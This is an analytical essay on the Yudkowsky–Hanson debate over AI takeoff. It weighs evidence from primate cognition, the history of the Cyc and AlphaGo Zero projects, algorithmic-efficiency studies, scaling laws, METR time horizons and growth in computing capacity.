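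This result supports culture less strongly than it appears to. Although a child of that age already has a much larger brain than a chimpanzee, the child's mind is still developing, and the result does not show how an adult who had grown up without culture would perform. The battery is also not a very good test of what a larger brain is for, because it may be too coarse to detect differences in general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored largely the same as apes, whose brains are considerably larger. Ravens also matched great apes on a version of the battery.

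Dean and colleagues (2012) gave a puzzle box to groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys to test whether each group could build up a solution in stages. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* explains that longer sequences of actions released better rewards, so a group could improve on what its members had already learned. The more advanced solutions spread among the children but not among the chimpanzees or monkeys. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* adds that the children often taught, imitated and shared with one another, which the experimenters did not see the other animals do.

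Chimpanzees may also be reluctant to give up a method that works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes experiments in which chimpanzees learned a laborious way of getting a food token out of a box, then saw a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. When the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, most of those that had watched a skilled chimpanzee switched. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on 167 American children aged three to five. Most of those who had started with an inefficient method adopted a better one after seeing it.

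The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people depend on this kind of inheritance even for survival. His examples include European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers had ordinary human brains but had not learned how to find and prepare the local food, which the local people knew from earlier generations. These examples show that human intelligence achieves little without the right culture, but not that a chimpanzee could have used that culture.

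### Copying in chimpanzees and bumblebees

Until recently, some researchers argued that the ability to copy separates humans from other animals. In their view, an ape never learns know-how from another ape. It may notice where others find food or which objects they use, but it works out the technique for itself, so ape traditions contain only what any individual could have invented. Two experiments published in March 2024 cast doubt on this.

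The first is *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024). The experimenters put a food dispenser in each of two enclosures at a Zambian sanctuary. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer back. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months, or apparently in the next eight, when the experimenters were no longer monitoring closely. The experimenters then trained one female from each group and let the others watch. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned to use the dispenser.

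The order in which the chimpanzees learned fitted a model in which each success an animal watched raised its rate of learning by at least 46% of the rate for an average female learning alone. By that estimate, a chimpanzee that had watched ten successes would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as one that had watched none. But copying was hard. Every learner had seen at least nine successes, and one chimpanzee, Renate, saw 406 without ever succeeding. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also could not tell whether the learners had copied the technique itself or had picked up simpler cues about what to use and where.

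In the second experiment, described in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), a bee could open a box only by pushing aside a blue tab and then a red one. The first push brought no reward. No untrained bee opened the box in 12 days of access, or in 24 days for one colony. The experimenters had to reward the first push temporarily to train the demonstrators. But 5 of 15 bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned to open the box without ever being rewarded for the first push.

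If bumblebees can learn something that they seem unable to discover, this ability cannot explain how humans reached the Moon. The more important difference is probably that humans keep adding to what they copy. Wild chimpanzees may do this to a modest extent. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* discusses the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that chimpanzees' techniques for cracking nuts and for extracting honey and termites built up over time. However, researchers infer that history from differences between groups and have not observed it directly.

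### Brains that copy well make culture accumulate

The two explanations are less opposed than they seem, because better brains can help culture accumulate. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. It then takes an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts for a copy to fail. That is 10 attempts if p is 90%, 20 if it is 95% and 100 if it is 99%. A slight improvement in the brain can therefore make a skill last much longer, which gives people more time to improve it. Ngo used this calculation, based on work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, to argue that culture may become useful quite abruptly. A commenter replied that skills differ in difficulty, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually.

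Brains contribute more than accurate copying. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked chains of people to build baskets that could carry as much rice as possible. Some people watched a predecessor or were taught, while others could only examine finished baskets. Baskets improved just as much in the chains where people could only examine them, even though those people copied less faithfully. Teaching mainly made the baskets more robust. People can look at an object, figure out why it works and change it, which seems closer to general intelligence than to imitation.

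Culture may in turn change the brain. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species in zoos with similar conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems. One would expect this if generations of learning from others had favoured animals that also learn well alone, but a comparison of two species cannot rule out other causes.

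Asking what percentage of the human advantage comes from brains therefore makes little sense. A better brain is more useful in a group with a lot to teach, and a group can teach more if its members have better brains. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2013 when he suggested that chimpanzees with a perfect way to share skills would probably still never understand linear algebra. He used humans as an example of a mind that pulled ahead through better design, but they pulled ahead as a population, through better design and accumulated knowledge together.

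### AI that inherits human culture

An AI that learns from text starts with a large part of human culture. Neither side made this possibility central to the chimpanzee argument in 2008. If culture accounts for most of human power, learning it should make AI very capable very quickly. But this account favors Hanson, because any developer with similar text and enough computing power can get the same gain, and the gain comes only once. A system that has learned what people wrote down must then help discover new things, which may take experiments as well as thought.

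If an AI's design matters more than the text it learns from, a developer with a better design could get much further than its rivals with the same text, just as humans would presumably get further than chimpanzees in the same library. That would support Yudkowsky's position, provided that the better design does not soon leak.

Even if culture put humans ahead, an AI takeoff could still be fast. Developers can copy a trained system exactly and run thousands of copies, so a skill it has learned need not degrade as it spreads. Yudkowsky suggested that humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold at which minds begin to pool their knowledge, but he also noted that the first 1% might bring most of the benefit. A thousand people who share a little might outperform a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand perfect sharers might not outperform a hundred million who share a little.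 He answered that the printing press seemed to bring larger gains than this would predict, but the history of one species is not enough evidence to settle the matter.

A developer could also keep its systems' discoveries secret. Its copies would then share a private culture, protected from rivals somewhat as the species boundary protected early humans' advantages from chimpanzees, but secrecy would be a much weaker barrier. Chimpanzees were unaware of those advantages and could not have acquired human genes anyway. A rival developer can use a leader's products, read its publications and hire its staff, so the comparison depends on how long secrets last in practice.

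*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. A good reason to agree is that before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died, and only slow genetic changes carried over. Culture gave humans a second, much faster channel between generations. AI developers have had such a channel from the beginning, because they can save what a system has learned, copy it and use it to train the next one. They may still find ways to make much better use of it, but AI cannot repeat the leap from having almost no culture to having one.

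## Does AI advance by a few deep insights or by accumulated knowledge?

Hanson thought a mind is powerful mostly because of what it has accumulated, and he applied this view both to AI and to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In his 7 December 2008 post "Wrapping Up", he wrote that he suspected the dispute over locality depended on how much a system's architecture matters and how quickly people can find new insights into it.

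Hanson defined a system's architecture as its most important and least modular features, and its content as its small modular ones. In a chess program, for example, the method of searching through possible moves is architecture, and the library of recorded openings is content. Hanson imagined a large community of AI developers who have real customers, mostly follow common standards, and improve their systems by adding shared content. If having more content lets them add content faster, the whole industry might grow very quickly. But one project could hardly get far ahead, because whatever it added would be small compared with the content already shared.

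### Twenty insights

Hanson then considered the alternative by supposing that there are twenty deep insights into architecture, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness, and that each doubling is just enough to let the project find the next insight. Together they multiply effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million. Hanson wrote that this would be nowhere near enough, so a foom would need many more insights or much more powerful ones.

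Twenty insights would come closer to being enough than Hanson thought. He was comparing them with his own estimate of about 66 doublings, but a project that starts with real programmers and computers needs only about 23, and twenty insights would supply most of those. The better objection is that the project stalls if any one insight turns out to be weak or the next is unusually hard to find. Hanson asked what evidence there was for such a dense sequence of insights. In AI research he had seen "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts", and too much effort spent on the architecture of systems that had hardly any content.

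Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He expected AI to consist largely of such insights. The day after "Wrapping Up", he wrote that he had tried hard to work out why he believed this, but he gave no answer. At Jane Street in 2011 he gave several reasons. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common factor. People also make systematic errors in reasoning that a better design might avoid. Finally, the invention of science, a discovery about how to make discoveries, led to progress in many fields at once.

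Hanson answered each argument. The correlation between test scores might come from brain chemistry, or from clever people having children together. Errors may result from thinking quickly and with little effort. Science required enough people to be in contact with one another, but no change to the brain. He added that, according to research, most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. All of this is indirect evidence, and it leaves open what engineers might find when they write minds in software.

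Hanson's best illustration of his view was a comparison between minds and cities. In a 2010 post, "Is the City-ularity Near?", he noted that the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organised. Yet nobody fears that a genius will discover a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one, and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and Hanson thought minds were similar. The comparison explains his intuition but does little to justify it, since some complicated things have simple theories. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that Hanson was conflating whether compact insights into intelligence exist with whether anyone would find them in a reasonable time.

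### Cyc and neural networks

Hanson's favourite example of the content approach was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Its staff entered facts as logical statements (for example, that a particular person is an engineer), and a program drew conclusions from them. Lenat started Cyc after Eurisko stalled. He concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they had so little knowledge, and that people would have to supply it until a system had enough to read and learn for itself.

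In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson called this view reasonable. He granted that other architectures might work better and that Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense. But he thought its knowledge base had a "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration", and he expected serious AI projects to import it.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc would be left with strings linked to other strings, because only the English labels had connected its statements to the world. Hanson objected that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced all their words with random strings. That is true, but the person would still know what a dog looks like.

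Yudkowsky was just as dismissive of neural networks, the approach that eventually worked. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" he described telling an acquaintance that he was "emphatically not" using them. The acquaintance liked neural networks because they solved problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance of how a system works cannot be what makes it work. He listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence: buying a computer as powerful as the brain and running the most advanced neural networks on it, waiting for intelligence to emerge from the internet, entering a huge number of common-sense facts, copying the brain, and evolving a mind by simulated natural selection. He said only the last two would eventually work.

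He also objected that someone who built an AI this way could not predict whether it would do anything good. This objection has held up much better, since it does not depend on neural networks failing.

### What arrived

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected anything much like a language model. The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the predictions in the debate, credits Yudkowsky with winning the dispute over Cyc, and few people would disagree. Developers of leading AI systems have not needed Cyc's knowledge. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Cyc might not have enough content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

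Hanson's forecast that emulations would come first has done almost as badly. He expected them two to six decades after 2008, so they could still arrive on time, but they will almost certainly not come first. AI systems already complete a large share of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, while the same essay judged emulations to be as distant as they had been in 2008. The mistake has some bearing on his theory, because an emulation would come with everything its human original had learned, which made it a natural favourite for someone who thought content was the hard part. Hanson considered typing human content into a machine and copying a brain, but overlooked training a model on human writing, which is the method that succeeded.

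In "Shared AI Wins", posted on 6 December 2008, Hanson wrote that creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture was "pure fantasy". He thought that a mind, like a cell or an economy, needs a lot of good content as well as good structure. Pretraining a language model is very close to what he dismissed, since the network begins with almost no built-in knowledge of language.

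A defender of Hanson could reply that text is hardly raw data, because people have already put their knowledge into it. In the comments under the same post, Hanson told Yudkowsky that good rules of inference would not get an AI very far, and that its builders would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". This describes what a language model needs better than anything Yudkowsky wrote in the debate. Hanson was right about how much content an AI would need, though he overestimated how much work people would have to do to organise it.

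Yudkowsky erred in the opposite direction. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. He also expected an AI to start with less built-in knowledge than a baby and work out most of the rest for itself. Progress instead took enormous amounts of computing power and text. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates the change to 2012, when the creators of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, ran their code on graphics chips and so could train a much larger network than before. According to the essay, the computing power used in training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. Hanson had written in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously".

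Hardware's contribution is harder to judge. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* asked readers to imagine sending either modern chips or the papers that explain modern methods back to 2008. The commenter thought researchers with the papers could have got quite far on the computers they had. This seems plausible for small models, but nobody in 2008 could have afforded to train a large one.

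The evidence also cannot yet refute Yudkowsky's claims about small computers and little data, because they concerned what a well-understood design could do, and nobody has found that design. Children learn to speak from far less language than a model needs, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. But Yudkowsky was wrong to expect that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. In his published conversation with Ngo, he accepted that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, who had more or less predicted it. Yudkowsky still doubted that anyone could reach human-equivalent performance just by making the same design bigger.

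### The AlphaGo Zero exchange

The two men had an earlier chance to test their theories in October 2017, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Previous versions had started by studying games between human experts, and used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned only by playing against itself. After three days it was better than any person.

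Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program improved when its designers discarded all the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. One laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design, whereas Hanson had expected an AI company to depend on specialised components from many suppliers. Computer Go had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than humans in about two years, without any self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting that AlphaGo would not improve so fast.

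Hanson replied that the result fitted his view too. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. He had never denied that architecture matters a lot in a simple tool. But people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and he doubted that the last tool needed for human-level AI would be powerful enough to let its discoverers overtake the world. He suggested that the complexity of the strongest broadly capable systems would be better evidence.

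Go was a poor test of the general question. A computer can play millions of games at almost no cost, and the rules determine who won each one, whereas a company learning to sell insurance has to wait for customers. Yudkowsky foresaw this objection and replied that Go had still taken humans centuries to learn. But language models have not matched AlphaGo Zero's complete independence from human knowledge. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, and it can lead a model to discover methods that nobody showed it, but they apply it to a network already trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

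The later evidence on complexity favours Yudkowsky. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's post some years later and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a very simple, standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten all sorts of specialised programs. Both systems had a broad range of abilities, which Hanson had said would make for a better test, and their builders had not assembled them from hundreds of separate tools.

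A language model therefore has a simple architecture and a vast amount of content, stored in billions of learned parameters. Most of its ability lies in that content, as Hanson expected, though a simple, general method could acquire it, as Yudkowsky argued. The content is also less modular than Hanson imagined. A developer cannot easily insert one model's knowledge of chemistry into another, and usually trains the second model on similar text instead. Another commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* observed that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, which Hanson's theory would not have predicted.

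### What measured progress consists of

Researchers can now partly measure how much of AI's progress comes from large steps, usually by estimating how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old one's performance. A method that needs a tenth as much gives a tenfold efficiency gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates for language models, which imply that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months.

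Katja Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go and several other kinds of problem suggested that algorithms tend to improve in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarises her as finding that these improvements followed a fairly smooth curve over years and contributed roughly half as much as better hardware, or the same amount. This is close to what Hanson would have predicted.

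In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern network, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the changes less than doubled the computing power required. Multiplying the individual increases gave a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9, because some of the components' benefits overlapped.

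Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at different sizes. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, networks that process a passage one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, processes the words together and learns which ones are relevant to which. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew with computing power. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

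Another change also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. Two years later DeepMind showed that they should increase the amount of training text just as fast. Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to the computing budgets of 2023, with these results:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
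|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 11.7 | 100% |

If these figures are right, one change of architecture produced almost three-quarters of the progress that could be explained, and all the minor improvements together produced about an eighth. This is the best quantitative evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a few insights matter most.

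But the exact numbers are very uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model of 2023. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, pointed out that the results depend on extending a trend across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. An earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gave the total as 6,930, roughly twice the present figure. The LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on Transformers. It seems fairly safe to say that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, since it did so within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but the factor of 352 could easily be wrong by a lot.

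### How much comes from better data

Ho doubted that new algorithms could explain all of the measured progress. He guessed that the computing power needed for a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, though he thought anything from twofold to fiftyfold was plausible. At the tenfold rate, DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, should be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, but the two have quite similar designs. Ho concluded that better training data probably explained much of the difference.

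He drew on an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers trained early language models on whatever text they could collect from the web. Millidge suggested that Llama 2, an older model from Meta, probably still contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than Alibaba's newer Qwen3, and that nobody cares about this difference. Developers now choose, rewrite and generate text to train models to do what they want. They also pay other companies for data. Millidge estimated that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories. These companies are about the closest thing to the market in content that Hanson expected.

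Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12 times as much computing power, compared with only 3.7 times for moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, so a better recipe did not need a particular collection of text to be useful.

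Most of the apparent conflict between this result and that of Gundlach and colleagues comes from what each team measured. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison begins after the largest architectural change. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They judged models by how well the models predicted a fixed body of text, which is a poor way to detect the benefit of choosing better training text. Together, the two studies suggest that one very large change in architecture came in 2017, and that content then contributed more than further design changes.

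Patel and Han warned against concluding that later work on models was unimportant. Much of it made larger training runs possible, by preventing failures that appear only in very large networks or by using chips' memory better. A comparison of small models shows little of this benefit. Hanson had this sort of accumulated detail in mind when he compared minds to cities. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. One commenter on the 2008 predictions thought the main difference was more computing power, along with the engineering needed to use it.

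These studies contain little about reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credited with many of the gains of the previous two years. The breakdown of progress since 2024 could therefore be quite different.

### Large steps that need large computers

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change Hanson's view of intelligence. The obvious candidate is the Transformer, a single, simple idea that improved almost everything developers tried it on. Hanson underestimated how large one architectural step could be.

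This evidence gives less support to the rest of Yudkowsky's case. A fast takeoff driven by insights would need many of them in quick succession, and Gundlach and colleagues found two changes of this kind in eleven years. The Transformer's benefit was also spread over time, so no developer suddenly had a system hundreds of times better than everyone else's. They estimated the Transformer's advantage at about 77-fold with 2017 computing budgets, and most of the later gain came only as developers spent more.

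An insight that helps mainly at large scale is of little use to a small project. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve an AI only as long as it has enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, an automated researcher might discover years' worth of better algorithms in a week, but its developer would have to wait for more chips before gaining much from them. An insight of this kind may also look unremarkable in a small experiment, so a team without large computers might discard it. This is a serious difficulty for the version of Yudkowsky's scenario that begins on a desktop computer. It does not rule out insights that help at every scale, though only small insights of that kind are on record so far.

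Reliance on content slows AI progress less than Hanson supposed, because machines may be able to produce the content themselves. Patel and Han reported that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested automated researchers could improve training data just by testing many versions and keeping the best. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating. It reaches this conclusion in response to the objection that an AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect.

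Gains that depend on scale also go mostly to whoever has the most computing power. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms may have improved efficiency only about twentyfold at small scales, less than hardware did over a similar period, but thousands of times over for developers with the largest budgets. An unnoticed project in a basement would therefore be at a severe disadvantage. But a company that already owned a large share of the world's AI chips could gain more from the next advance like the Transformer than any of its smaller rivals, even if they all learned of it at the same time.

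## Does AI progress show diminishing returns?

Hanson's fourth objection, that developers take the easy gains first, applies to every source of progress, whether new designs, better training text or more computing power. An AI trying to improve itself would face the same problem, so its growth would slow unless its abilities rose faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

An activity has diminishing returns when each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before. Researchers have measured AI's inputs in years, people and computing power, and its output in prediction errors, test scores and the length of the tasks a model can finish. Returns diminish steeply on some of these measures and hardly at all on others.

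### An answer from evolution

In June 2008, Yudkowsky addressed a strong version of the objection, that an AI might need exponentially more rewriting for each equal step in ability. He argued, in the early exchange that he and Hanson reprinted, that natural selection had exerted roughly constant pressure on the human lineage and did not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step. He also thought that people who extrapolate trends should plot improvement against effort rather than time, because an AI that improves itself changes the amount of effort.

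Hanson answered that an AI able to change every part of itself might not have "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes". Yudkowsky had already conceded that his comparison was only an analogy.

The comparison also lacks a unit of progress. Whether natural selection took equal time over equal steps depends on whether the steps are measured by brain size, problem-solving ability or number of descendants, and nobody can say which of these corresponds to a step in AI design.

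### Scaling laws

By 2020, researchers could quantify the objection. That year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, based on experiments at OpenAI. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, its average error in predicting text it had not seen. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the model's size, data or computing power.

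*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate loss. Given the words "I really like", a model assigns a probability to the word that follows in the text, "chocolate". The loss for that word is the natural logarithm of its probability, without the minus sign. The model's overall loss is the average of this value across every token (a word or word fragment) in the test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

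Kaplan and colleagues found that, when a developer divides computing power sensibly between a larger model and more training, loss follows

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant that they fitted to the data. Doubling C multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, which is a cut of about 3.4%. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply C by 2^(1/0.05). That is 2^20, or about a million.

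In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a different formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training text, and A and B are fitted constants. E, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain however large the model and however long its training, because even a perfect reader can't always predict the next word. They showed the benefit of increasing training text as fast as model size with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed a model four times as large that had used the same computing power on less text.

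By their formula Chinchilla's loss was about 1.94, so better training could have removed only the last 0.25. With the best balance of size and text, that removable part falls in proportion to C^(−0.15). The two formulas give these results:

| Increase in computing power | Fall in loss (Kaplan and colleagues) | Fall in removable loss (Hoffmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.4% | 10% |
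| 10 times | 11% | 30% |
| 100 times | 21% | 51% |
| 1 million times | 50% | 88% |

The second column of results looks much better, mainly because it leaves out the part of the loss that nothing can reduce. Under both formulas, each further cut of a given percentage still takes the same multiple of computing power, so the number of chips needed rises exponentially. These are clearly diminishing returns, as one would expect from Hanson's objection. They have also been remarkably regular, with some of the trends in the 2020 paper holding over more than seven orders of magnitude and no point at which further spending stopped helping.

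### Why loss is a poor measure of usefulness

A 3.4% cut in loss may be worth very little or a great deal, depending on which tokens the model predicts better. Most tokens in a document are easy to predict, such as those at the end of a common phrase. A few are hard, such as those in the result of a calculation or the line that fixes a bug. If a model improves only on the hard ones, its average loss barely changes, even though people pay for models that get those tokens right.

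Small improvements also compound over long passages and tasks. If one model's average loss per token is 0.15 lower than another's, it gives the correct text of a 100-token passage e^15 times as much probability, or about three million times. Similarly, a model with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at every step will finish a 69-step task about half the time. If that chance falls to 0.1%, it will finish a task of about 690 steps equally often. This is only a rough guide, because real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

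Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in December 2026. He explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that the measure applies to the model that comes out of pretraining and does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

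In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how general this effect is. He took 19 reasoning-trained models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured each pretrained model's loss on text that appeared after its training. He then used that loss and the release date to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one number. At any given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) did not show up in loss. Ivanov was unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' unpublished models.

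Nobody knows in advance which abilities will come with which level of loss, as Yudkowsky himself remarked when OpenAI published its figures in November 2026. This limits what either side can conclude from a scaling law, which predicts only the loss.

### Ability measured by the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to relate to work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

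p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty, and the AI itself may finish much sooner than a person would. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is several times shorter than h.

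In January 2026 the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR had originally estimated that the best models' horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an account of a later update, reports that the horizons of 2024 and 2025 models doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. If that pace continued, the leading horizon would have passed 50 hours by the end of 2026. Horizons that long are hard to measure because evaluators have to find tasks that take an expert more than a week and pay experts to do them.

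On this measure progress has been exponential and has sped up. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, checked whether other measures show the same pattern. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and tested how well each curve predicted the rest. Progress had accelerated on three of four measures: METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics tests. A separate straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, fitted best. These models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as others.

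The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them much for this kind of test. Epoch AI also warned that the three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well. Progress on other kinds of work may have been slower.

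More recent scores show no levelling off. Epoch AI sets OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 on its index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. That is a gain of 24 points in about 15 months, a little faster than the 16.6 points a year that Epoch gives for the leading reasoning models. However, the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the index, and there is no reason to think that going from 150 to 160 takes the same gain in ability as going from 120 to 130. Time horizons have a similar problem, since a two-day task may be worth either more or less than twice as much as a one-day task.

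### The inputs grew too

AI can progress rapidly despite diminishing returns if its inputs also grow rapidly, as they have. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the total computing power of the world's AI chips had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, counted only new chips and found in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before the next generation of chips.

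Newer chips also do more useful work than their raw speed suggests. In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

The leading companies' spending on computing has grown at similar rates. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending was rising about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

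Compared with these figures, the tenfold annual rise in time horizons looks like an increasing return on computing power, while the annual fall in loss looks like a very poor one. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the companies were also hiring more researchers and finding better methods. A developer can also get better results by letting a model work longer on each task, which costs more every time someone uses it. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this does not explain most of the gains. If it did, they would be expensive to deploy and hard to continue. One reader proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizons do.

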